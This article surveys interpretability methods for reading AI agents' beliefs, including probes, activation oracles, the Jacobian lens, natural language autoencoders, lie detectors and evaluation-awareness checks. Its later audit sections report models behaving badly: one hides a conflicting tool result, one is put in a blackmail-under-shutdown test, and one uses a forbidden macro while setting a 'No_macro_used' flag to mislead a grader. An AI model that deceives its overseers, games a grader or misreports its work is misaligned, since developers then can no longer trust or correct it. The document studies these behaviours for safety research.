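A linear probe can detect only the information it was trained to predict. If a Capture the Flag agent had tracked which opponent was the weakest player, Jaderberg and colleagues would have missed this unless one of their 200 questions was about it.

A probe also can't indicate that none of its possible answers is right. Suppose someone trains a probe to predict which of seven floors the office robot is on. The probe's probabilities for the seven floors always add up to 1, so it will favour some floor even if the robot has gone out to the car park and its network represents it as outdoors.

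Even a correct reading shows only that the information is present, not that the agent uses it. Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022), in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, make this criticism of all decoders, which are tools trained to translate a network's internal state into a readable form. Suppose the robot turns back at locked doors, and a probe reads "locked" from its activations each time. If a red lamp lights up above each locked door, the robot may be reacting only to the lamp, and the probe's readings would still match its behaviour.

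Steering can distinguish between the two explanations. A researcher changes the activations just enough for the probe to read "unlocked", without changing the representation of the lamp, and checks whether the robot drives on. If it does, the decoded information affects its behavior. If it doesn't, the probe may have found the wrong direction in the activations. In Sokoban, for example, Taufeeque and colleagues controlled the agent's movements far more often by changing the right channels directly than by steering with a probe.

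### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that has learned to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs by fine-tuning a copy of the model they wanted to read. The oracle's prompt gives the layer number, one placeholder token for each activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, a program adds each activation *v* to the vector *h* at its placeholder:

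new *h* = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* / ‖*v*‖

Here ‖*h*‖ is the length of *h*. The scaling gives the added vector the same length as the one already there, so the oracle can accept activations from different layers.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. In some, the oracle had to answer questions about a hidden instruction, such as one telling the model to talk like a pirate. In others, it had to answer yes/no questions about a text, and in the rest, it had to identify the tokens just before or after the activations. Training took only 10 hours on one high-end processor for a model with 8 billion parameters.

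They then tried the oracles on tasks that differed from this training. In one, 20 models had learned to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internal state. On three of four such tasks, the oracles did at least as well as every other method tested, including those that use only text.

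An oracle can give a correct answer without reading anything the model has concluded. Activations contain much of the text that produced them, so the oracle may reconstruct the text and answer from that, which researchers call text inversion. Text inversion can't explain the oracle's success with the secret words, which weren't in the prompt.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) designed training questions to discourage text inversion. A separate language model splits a piece of written reasoning in two and asks a question about the second part that is hard to answer from the words of the first part but might be answerable from the activations. These questions and other changes, such as giving the oracle activations from five layers instead of one, raised its score on their benchmark from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance.

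The wording of a question can affect the answer. Bauer and colleagues found that some oracles tend to answer "no" whatever the question. On one task, an oracle was right only 50% of the time, but the difference between its "yes" and "no" scores still ranked a true case above a false one 83% of the time. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a similar precaution. To find out whether a model believes it is in "evaluation or in deployment", the researchers question the oracle with the two options in both orders and average the results.

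An oracle may also omit something that the activation contains. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation represents from what an oracle can describe, and reports that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens needs no question. It lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say, either immediately or later. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, build and use it in three steps:

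1. They take the residual stream at one layer and position and calculate how a small change to it would alter the final layer, at that position and every later one. For small changes this relationship is linear, so a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, describes it.
2. They average these matrices over many positions in 1,000 prompts, which gives one matrix for each layer.
3. To read an activation, they multiply it by its layer's matrix and apply the step that the model normally uses to turn its final layer into a score for every token. The tokens with the highest scores are the readout.

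In symbols, let *h*(*t*) be the residual stream at the chosen layer and position *t*, and *f*(*t′*) the final layer's residual stream at position *t′*. Then

*J* = average of ∂*f*(*t′*) / ∂*h*(*t*) over all prompts and all positions *t′* ≥ *t*

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* norm(*Jh*))

*W* is the model's own output matrix, norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1.

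The averaging matters because an activation's effect in a single prompt depends on how the model uses it there. The average keeps the words that the activation tends to make the model output across many contexts, even if the model won't output them in this one. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out *J* and applies the output matrix directly to the activation. This works well in late layers but often gives unreadable results in earlier ones.

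Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the readout included "spider", a word that is in neither the prompt nor the answer. They measured how strongly the activations pointed towards "spider" and towards "ant", then swapped the two values without changing anything else. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time.

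The direction for "spider" might already contain part of the answer "8", in which case the swap would have changed the answer directly. To check, the researchers also swapped the answer itself. Swapping the intermediate word took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model works out the animal first and then uses it. Similarly, when Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the readout list at successively later layers.

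Another experiment shows why a readout needs a steering test. When Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the readout whatever the model had to do next. The researchers then replaced it with "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model now named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Only the answer about the author depended on the word, which the readout alone could not have shown.

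The lens can also miss information that a model uses. Given text with lines of a fixed width, Sonnet 4.5 started new lines in about the right places, yet the readouts contained no numbers until the researchers asked how long a line was. The words in a readout account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations, but that small part seems to matter most for what the model can report. When the researchers split a concept's representation in two, swapping the part that the lens can read put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the much larger remainder.

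The form of the readout seriously limits its use for reading beliefs. Each entry is a single token, so "prompt injection" (text planted to hijack a model) appears as two separate entries, and an idea with no short name may not appear at all. The list also doesn't show how its entries are related, so a list containing "Carla", "Bob" and "coffee" can't show who knows what is in the cup. The scores measure how strongly the activation favours saying each word, not degrees of belief. If a robot's readout includes both "fourth" and "seventh", their scores don't show how likely the robot is to be on each floor.

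Later versions mainly improve the matrix. Readouts from the first third of a model's layers are mostly noise. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* traces part of the problem to errors that build up as the calculation works backwards from the final layer, and changes how the calculation passes through certain components. For a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appeared at layer 2 with the new version and at layer 14 with the original.

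Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, include this change in their J++ lens. They also sort each layer's activations into clusters, compute a Jacobian for each cluster, and combine the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. The result is still one matrix per layer, so people can use it exactly like the original. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier version, though it still returns a list of tokens.

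The Jacobian lens may not suit every model. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that it did worse than the logit lens on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. That test averaged over 30 and then 150 sequences instead of 1,000 prompts, and the original experiments used much larger models, so either the model or the smaller sample could explain the failure. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* takes a favourable view of the lens but stresses that the set of activations it can describe only approximates the space in which a model thinks.

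### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder also needs no question, and it returns sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build it from two copies of the model they want to read. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation *h* and writes a description *z*. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. The researchers train both to minimize the average squared error:

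loss = average of ‖*h* − reconstructor(*z*)‖²

They report the result as the share of variance explained, which is 1 minus the loss divided by the average squared distance of activations from their mean. A reconstructor that always returned the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

Training can't start from unmodified copies, because the verbalizer has never received an activation as input and would write nonsense. To give training a warm start, the researchers take an activation from the end of a piece of text and have Claude Opus 4.5 list the features of the text that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write this list from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. After this step, the reconstructions typically explain 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations.

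After that, the two copies train together. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning favours the ones that let the reconstructor reproduce the activation with the smallest error. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from moving too far from its starting point. By the end of training, the autoencoders explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

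The loss doesn't reward a description for being readable or true, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so they seem to depend mainly on the ordinary meaning of the words. The descriptions still contain many false details, and the researchers read them for recurring themes.

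A high score doesn't guarantee that a description includes what matters. An autoencoder that explains 70% of the variance misses the other 30%, and the Jacobian lens experiments suggest that less than 10% of the variance can have a large effect on a model's answers.

The researchers can test whether a description matters by editing it, as they did with the rabbit in the couplet. In another test, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a hidden instruction that even numbers earned a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its activations did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description at one token and steered the model to match the edit, it gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it in a random direction. The edit contained no new number for the model to repeat,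 so it probably changed the model's belief about what was rewarded. But the model's preference for even numbers was fragile and did not seem to occur in the publicly available version.

An autoencoder is more likely than an oracle to reveal something nobody thought to ask about. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that they would have thought to ask whether Claude Opus 4.6 took a user writing in English to be Russian. They also consider an unprompted mention stronger evidence than an answer, because a question such as "Does the model think the user is Russian?" suggests a plausible answer that an oracle may repeat. An oracle is more convenient for someone who already has a specific question, since an autoencoder's description may not mention the subject.

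Autoencoders also need a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, joint training alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. The Jacobian lens needs only one matrix multiplication for each layer it reads.

### Asking the agent

People who have only the text can read the agent's written reasoning, which Bauer and colleagues acknowledge gives the same insight as an oracle in many settings. An agent can also do work in writing that it would otherwise do in its activations. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest words in the lens's readout from Sonnet 4.5's activations, the model lost much less accuracy on maths problems if it wrote out its steps than if it answered directly.

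People can ask an agent follow-up questions about anything it hasn't written down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see two problems with this. The agent can draw new conclusions from the whole context when it is asked, so its answer may describe a belief it did not have when it acted. It may also answer dishonestly.

It is also unclear whether models can observe their own internal states at all. A model that says it was thinking about bread may just be guessing from the conversation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tests this by adding the representation of a concept to a model's activations and asking whether the model notices anything. The researcher knows which concept was added, so they can check the model's answer. According to Space Daily's *Researchers slipped a single word, 'bread', directly into an AI model's own neural activations* (2026),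 Claude Opus noticed the change about one time in five and raised no false alarms in 100 trials with nothing added. Lindsey describes the ability as "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

With these rates, a "yes" is far more informative than a "no". Suppose the chance that a researcher has added a concept is 50%. If the model reports nothing, the chance falls only to

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.44

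After no false alarms in 100 trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. Even at that rate, a "yes" would raise the chance to 0.87.

A model may also detect a change without reporting it. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel et al., 2026) studied a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model whose answers denied that anyone had added a concept, although the logit lens showed clear signs of detection in its residual stream. These signs weakened in the last layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how AI introspection works, the model's detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. Its answers then carried 1.05 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about which of nine concepts the researchers had added, so it often couldn't identify the concept.

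The Jacobian lens experiments suggest how such reports come about. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, then added the direction for a word such as "lightning" while it read the prompt. In most trials, the model named the right word when it reported what it had noticed, and the addition did not make it say the word earlier in its answer. Disabling the 1% of attention heads that best carry such directions between positions reduced the reporting rate from 54% to 9%, while disabling random heads did not reduce it. The reports therefore depend on the model's internal state and are not just guesses from the text.

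Researchers disagree about whether this counts as introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a valid test must be impossible to pass using the input alone, and must distinguish a model that represents its own states from one that is merely affected by them. They found that models could not reliably tell tampering with their activations from unusual changes to their input, so the models may only be detecting that something is odd. In other tests, models had to predict labels derived from their own internal states, and classifiers that saw only the input did just as well.

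In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated the concept experiments on a wide range of models and called the results "fairly messy". Shiller concluded that other factors can explain much of the apparent introspection. The models most likely to be able to introspect are commercial, and only the companies that make them can run these experiments on them.

An agent's report of its belief can be useful without being introspection in this demanding sense, as long as it varies reliably with the belief. But the experiments test only whether a model detects one strong, artificial addition. This falls far short of showing that it can list the beliefs behind an ordinary decision.

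### Training an agent to act on what it states

Another approach is to make an agent's statements part of what causes its actions. Roy and colleagues did this in 2022 with a method they call causal self-talk. Their agent moves around a simulated building with four ducks, each in a different room and with a nonsense name such as "dax" or "gavagai". The agent is rewarded for touching the duck it has been told to find. Between trials, the environment shuffles the names 10% of the time, so the agent has to remember which duck is where and notice when this changes.

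At every step, a decoder turns the agent's memory into a message that gives a room for each name. The researchers first tried feeding this message back to the agent as an extra input. The agent largely ignored it, because its memory already contained everything in the message.

Causal self-talk removes that redundancy during training. The program occasionally resets the agent's memory to its state at the start of the episode but leaves the latest message in place. The agent can then find the right duck quickly only if it uses the message. Over many resets, it learns to rely on its own earlier messages.

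Roy and colleagues first checked whether, in ordinary runs, the agent went to the room its message named as the duck's location. Agents with an ordinary decoder did about as well as those trained with causal self-talk. The researchers then replaced the message with one that named a random room. An ordinary decoder's message can't affect the agent, and feeding the message back without resets had hardly any effect. After training with resets, the agents were much more likely to go to the room in the false message.

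The method worked best when the resets happened during live play and the agent learned from the rewards that followed. It worked less well when the message was a sentence about one duck instead of a list covering all four. The training required the true location of every duck, which is easy to get from a simulator but rarely available elsewhere.

Some language-model agents are designed to choose each action from a written summary instead of the full history, which has a similar effect. Roy and colleagues' agent keeps its memory alongside the message. To make a false message change the agent's behaviour, the researchers also had to reset its memory, so the test doesn't show how much the agent relies on its messages when its memory is intact.

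## When does a readout show what the agent believes?

A readout can correctly identify information in an agent's activations that the agent doesn't believe. Suppose a probe decodes "north door locked" from the office robot's activations. The robot may have tried the door and found it locked. It may instead have read a note it doesn't trust, be working out what it would do if the door were locked, or be keeping track of Ana's mistaken belief that it's locked. The probe could give the same reading in all four cases.

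### Four standards

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for treating something in a model's activations as a belief. Each is a matter of degree.

| Standard | What it requires | A probe that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly correct on questions the model should know the answer to | rates "Paris is in Spain" as highly as "Paris is in France" |
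| Coherence | The readings fit together logically and survive rewording | rates both "penguins can fly" and "penguins cannot fly" as true |
| Uniformity | One way of reading works for every subject | works for statements about numbers but not about cities |
| Use | The model relies on the representation to choose its output | finds a direction that researchers can reverse without changing what the model does |

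Levinstein and Herrmann's earlier paper, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), shows why accuracy isn't enough. They examined a probe that Azaria and Mitchell had trained to tell true sentences from false ones. The training sentences included "Paris is the capital of France" but nothing like "Paris is not the capital of France". When the test included negated sentences, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probe had some training on other negations. The probe had learned something that merely coincided with truth in the original sentences. For example, a probe that detected whether "Paris" and "capital of France" belong together would be right about the plain sentence and wrong about the negated one.

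Adding negations to the training data removes only one such coincidence. Researchers can label a sentence as true or false only if the answer is settled, and most settled facts are also widely believed and easy to check online. A probe might detect either of these properties instead of truth. The labeled data also can't include many of the questions people most want a model's view on, such as whether AI will surpass human intelligence within ten years.

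We can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. Burns and colleagues trained a probe on this kind of consistency in 2022, and Levinstein and Herrmann found that it generalized poorly too. They argue that many things besides a model's beliefs are coherent. For instance, the facts of a well-written novel are consistent with one another.

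The evidence on uniformity is mixed. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false can differ even between positively and negatively worded statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein consider this only weak evidence against a single representation of truth, and think better methods may reveal more uniformity.

To test whether a model uses the information a readout finds, Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether statements were true, changed its activations so that true statements resembled false ones, and checked whether its answers got worse. This test is harder outside a true-or-false quiz because the effect of a belief depends on the agent's goals. If someone makes the robot believe that a door is unlocked, it may drive through the door or lock it.

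The four standards don't cover how beliefs change, so a probe could meet all four on a set of general facts while the agent fails to update on what it has just seen. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss adding a requirement about belief change but leave the question open.

Later work treats coherence as a matter of degree. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) reports that larger models more often give consistent answers to related questions. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) finds little exact coherence in models' representations and proposes measuring how far they depart from it. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) separates coherence from use, since a decision-maker may act on the beliefs it reports even if they don't obey the laws of probability.

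### Models trained to lie

A lie detector has to distinguish what a model believes from what it says, so lie detection is a demanding test of belief readouts. The test requires models that believe the opposite of what they say. Training a model to make false statements doesn't guarantee that it disbelieves them. Smith and Chughtai (2025) point out that such a model may be following a conditioned reflex instead of deceiving. They argue that telling reflex from deception is difficult at best, and that for current models the evidence may not be enough to settle the question.

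Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to reason in writing about a hidden belief or behaviour but deny it in their answers. One of them believes that its user is female. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it reasons that the user is female and chooses the feminine verb form, but when the user asks about their own gender, it answers that it has no information. On new questions where the belief was relevant but not mentioned, the models with a belief about the user's gender acted on it in 60% of cases when built on one version of Qwen and in 78% when built on a newer one.

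Cooney and colleagues then tried several detectors, scoring each by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies it catches and the share of honest answers it clears. Guessing scores 0.50. Three detectors, which used activations or the probabilities of yes/no answers, had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85 when a prompt told ordinary models to lie. On the models trained to lie, their scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers had kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief, which gave this detector an advantage.

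Part of the drop may come from the threshold a detector uses to separate lies from honest answers. One probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52, yet it still ranked a lie above an honest answer about 75% of the time. Its scores still carried some information about lying, but the threshold chosen on ordinary text no longer suited these models. A threshold also affected an earlier study's report that this kind of probe caught at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and after correcting it they got 73%.

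These experiments also involve a circularity that is hard to avoid. Researchers can't show that a model has a hidden belief without detecting it in at least one setting, so beliefs that no method can detect never become test cases. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors may contribute to an audit but can't support a claim such as "there is at least a 95% probability that this model doesn't believe it has goal G".

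A model can also mislead people without stating anything false. If the robot has lost Ana's parcel and she asks about it, the robot might truthfully reply, "I went to your office this morning." Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models reliably deceive in this way. A probe that detects only false statements would not flag the robot's reply.

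### Beliefs, goals and suppositions

People need to know more about an agent than what it believes. Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that they need to know its propositional attitudes, which are its attitudes to things that can be true or false, such as that the north door is locked. An agent can believe this proposition, want it to be true, intend to make it true, give it a probability of 0.25 or suppose it for the sake of argument, and each attitude affects its actions differently.

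A list of active concepts therefore doesn't show what an agent believes. In Chalmers's example, the concepts "kill" and "humans" could both be active in a system that represents "kill humans" or in one that represents "don't kill humans". Knowing the whole proposition isn't enough either. A system that represents that banks often deny loans to a certain group may believe this or have it as a goal.

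Chalmers proposes a long-term aim called "thought logging", which means recording all the most relevant attitudes of an AI system over time. For the office robot, an entry might read "believes with probability 0.9 that the north door is locked; wants to deliver the parcel; intends to try the south door". The Jacobian lens can't produce such an entry because it returns single words. A natural language autoencoder writes sentences, but its training doesn't require it to state which attitude the model has.

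A log of activations would also be incomplete. Chalmers distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment from those an agent has but isn't using. A sleeping person, for example, still believes that Paris is the capital of France. In a neural network, the active attitudes would be in the activations and the inactive ones in the weights. A log made while the robot crosses the car park might contain nothing about the north door, even if the robot would act on a belief about that door as soon as it came back.

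Chalmers doesn't want the project to depend on whether AI systems have minds. Even a thermostat can represent that the room is at 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal. He counts such states as "generalized" attitudes and expects researchers to replace "belief" and "desire" with more precise categories where those terms fit AI systems poorly.

### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

On some accounts, to believe that a door is locked is to be disposed to act accordingly, for example by taking another route, looking for a key and warning visitors, and no particular representation inside the agent is required. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends a view of this kind. It allows for in-between cases, such as a robot that avoids the door but tells visitors it is open, and so has only some of the relevant dispositions. On this view, a probe's reading is evidence of a belief only to the extent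 that it predicts the wider pattern of dispositions.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) proposes a test for such a pattern. If a model acts as though it has a belief, a single number for the strength of that belief should predict its responses to many different questions, however each question frames the problem. The test covers screening for kidney disease, the bluffing game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments.

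Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many accounts of belief don't require an inner representation, but they look for one in language models for practical reasons. Economists can find out what people believe by paying them for accurate forecasts, but a model can't receive the money and may not care about it. Researchers can, however, read and change any of a model's activations. Herrmann and Levinstein also argued in 2024 that models' behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs. This argument is weaker now that many models work as agents on long tasks, because their actions provide more evidence.

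A more basic objection is that the concept of belief doesn't apply to language models at all. Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a model is trained to do with how it comes to do it well. Evolution selected humans for reproducing, and they came to track the truth about some things as a by-product. A model might likewise track the truth because this helps it predict text, and we need experiments to find out whether it does.

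### How often the descriptions are false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied the false details in their autoencoder's descriptions by running the version for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary texts. A second model picked out the claims checkable against the text and judged whether each was true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

Claims about a text's theme were correct more often than claims about names, quotations or other details. For example, the description of one text correctly identified its subject as Korean historical records, but included a false claim that the text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a set of royal annals. Most false claims were, like this one, related to the text.

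The researchers described the activations at the last ten tokens of each text, and claims that appeared at several positions were more likely to be true. They also deleted claims from a description one at a time and reconstructed the activation from the rest. Deleting a true claim usually worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the results were too noisy to test any single claim reliably.

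These results apply only to claims about the input. If the claim is that the model suspects a trick, we have no text to check it against, and the autoencoder may be more or less reliable about the model's suspicions than about Korean history. Repetition is also weaker evidence than it looks, because an autoencoder that systematically misreads a feature of the activations will repeat the mistake wherever that feature is present.

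### Does the model think it is being tested?

Evaluation awareness, a model's belief that it is being tested, shows how researchers can check a readout when nobody can observe the belief itself. One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer after learning that he is going to shut it down and that he is having an affair. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

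To check whether such descriptions follow the model's beliefs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed three things that should make the model more or less likely to think it is in a test. They described the activations at 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, and an automated grader decided whether each description referred to a test. They flagged a transcript if the grader found at least one description that did. The grader agreed 97% of the time with two of the researchers, who graded 186 descriptions by hand.

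They first compared tests with real use. The method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, including 7 in which the model never wrote that it might be in a test. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, some descriptions named the benchmark.

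They then steered the model using the difference between its activations for two matched prompts, one with a statement that it was being tested and one without. In all six evaluations they tried, steering towards "testing" increased the share of flagged transcripts and steering away reduced it.

Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same in every evaluation, though several of the differences could be due to chance.

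All three results are in the expected direction, but the size of the numbers means little. The share of transcripts flagged depends on how many tokens are sampled, so a 20% rate doesn't mean the model assigns a 20% probability to being in a test. If the descriptions were independent, only 0.45% of them would need to mention a test for 20% of transcripts to be flagged with 50 tokens sampled from each, and sampling 100 tokens would raise the rate to 36%. The comparison group had only 50 ordinary coding transcripts, 2 of which were flagged, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. An evaluation with a rate slightly above 5% may therefore be no different from ordinary coding.

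The method can also miss awareness that the model states in writing. In the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which the model wrote about being tested. The responses ran to thousands of tokens, so a sample of 50 tokens could easily skip the few sentences in which the model mentioned a test. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to those sentences didn't mention a test.

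It is harder to rule out that the method detects test material rather than a belief about being tested. The two Claude Code transcripts show how this can happen, since they were about evaluations. A model may also recognize a familiar exam question without concluding that it is taking an exam. Rewriting the question as a casual message both makes the situation more realistic and removes the exam format, so a method that responded only to the format would give the same result.

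### What the Jacobian lens gives access to

Gurnee and colleagues, who introduced the Jacobian lens, argue that the words in its readout belong to "a privileged set of internal representations" that a language model can report and reason with. They compare this set to the workspace in global workspace theory, a theory from neuroscience. It holds that most processing in the brain is unconscious, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a limited shared workspace from which many specialized processes can use it. If Gurnee and colleagues are right, the lens finds information that meets Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use better than most of what the activations contain.

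Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that models have subjective experiences. They acknowledge that they can't yet explain how information enters the workspace, and that they have no evidence of the separate specialized modules the theory describes in the brain.

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the finding. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, call the finding a landmark in consciousness research but also list differences between the model and the brain. For example, people can hold about three or four items in working memory, while the lens detected about 25 active concepts at once, though later analysis suggested that these amount to only about six distinct ideas.

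They also discuss an added experiment in which the model received ambiguous evidence. Its early layers represented the ambiguity, but the workspace in its later layers soon settled on one interpretation. If the same happened in a robot that was unsure between the fourth and seventh floors, a readout from the later layers might name only one floor and not show that the robot had been unsure.

In the same collection, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long accept that some representations, unlike most, are available for report and reasoning. They are less sure that these representations form a single stream with shared mechanisms, since some might serve arithmetic and others creative writing, with little influence on each other. They add that the lens may list the same idea several times, because a model's vocabulary can have separate tokens for "dog", "Dog" and "chien".

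Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reproduced the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B and is convinced that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results. Anthropic's check that a swap replaces an intermediate step rather than part of the answer gave a less clear result on Qwen. For some of the prompts he examined, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the step before it. Nanda expects the lens to produce many false positives and recommends it mainly for generating hypotheses. He takes no strong position on whether the comparison with a global workspace is right.

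The swaps often fail to produce the expected answer. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explanation of the paper, describes how replacing "France" with "China" changed a model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But across all tests of this kind, swaps at ordinary strength worked in only 76 of 192 trials (40%), and swaps at double strength worked in 101 (53%).

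## What does reading belief states add to an audit of AI decisions?

An auditor wants to know why an AI agent did something harmful because the remedy depends on the cause. Suppose the office robot leaves Ana's parcel outside an office she no longer uses. Its map may still show her there, in which case someone should correct the map. Or it may have read a notice about her move and kept its old belief. That is a fault in how it updates, and a new map will help only until somebody else moves. Or it may know where she is and use the nearest door because its reward counts every parcel it drops off, even if the recipient never gets it. In that case the designer has to fix the reward, because correcting the robot's beliefs would change nothing.

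The parcel ends up in the same place in all three cases. An auditor who can rerun the robot with a different map or a clearer notice can often work out the cause without looking inside it. Reading the robot's activations may be quicker, or may suggest an explanation that nobody had thought to test. In the audits published so far, reading activations has mainly helped by suggesting explanations, and investigators have usually needed other evidence to confirm them.

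### A tool that returned the wrong answer

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, automated tests showed that the model sometimes ignored surprising results from its tools. In one case that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined, a user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although its instructions required it to report results accurately.

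The transcript alone doesn't show whether the model misread the tool's output, overlooked it or chose to hide it. Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question and looked back at this answer when it wrote its reply. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature of a model's activations contributes to an output. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model was reading the problem. Its reply drew on both its own answer and the tool's, but more strongly on its own.

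The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The auditors concluded that the model had registered the mismatch as it wrote and had not planned to deceive. This conclusion is less certain than the explanation of where 491 came from. The attribution graph confirms that the model used its earlier answer, but doesn't show whether it meant to hide the tool's answer. The descriptions can also omit things that the activations contain, so the lack of earlier mentions of deception is only weak evidence that the model hadn't planned it.

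The right repair depends on the diagnosis. The model's belief about the sum was correct, so training it to trust its tools more would have made this answer worse. It needed training to report the disagreement between its belief and the tool's output.

### Faulty training data and a presumed grader

An early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian because it held a false belief about the user's first language. The user had mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

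The belief was so persistent that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. Removing them addresses the source of many mistaken beliefs, whereas telling the model that one user spoke English would have corrected only one.

A model can also give a wrong answer to a question it can answer correctly. In *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave 129 two-option questions to Claude Haiku 3.5, which answered all of them correctly. When the researchers added a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer, the model's accuracy fell to 48.1%.

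The model could get that score because it has lost access to the answer and is guessing, or because it still represents the answer but gives it only about half the time. Goel and colleagues found that features for harm and refusal together reduced the model's attention to the correct option. Suppressing one refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%. Refusal was therefore interfering with answering, and teaching the model more facts would not have fixed the problem.

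In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, the descriptions suggested that the model had a bad aim. During training, it had to complete a task without using macros, which are short programs that automate a series of steps. It used one anyway, and its script set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True". The model's written output didn't explain why, but according to descriptions of its activations, the variable was meant to mislead a grader it presumed existed. If the descriptions are right, the model knew that it had broken the rule. The developer would then need to stop rewarding work that only looks compliant, because explaining the rule again would not help.

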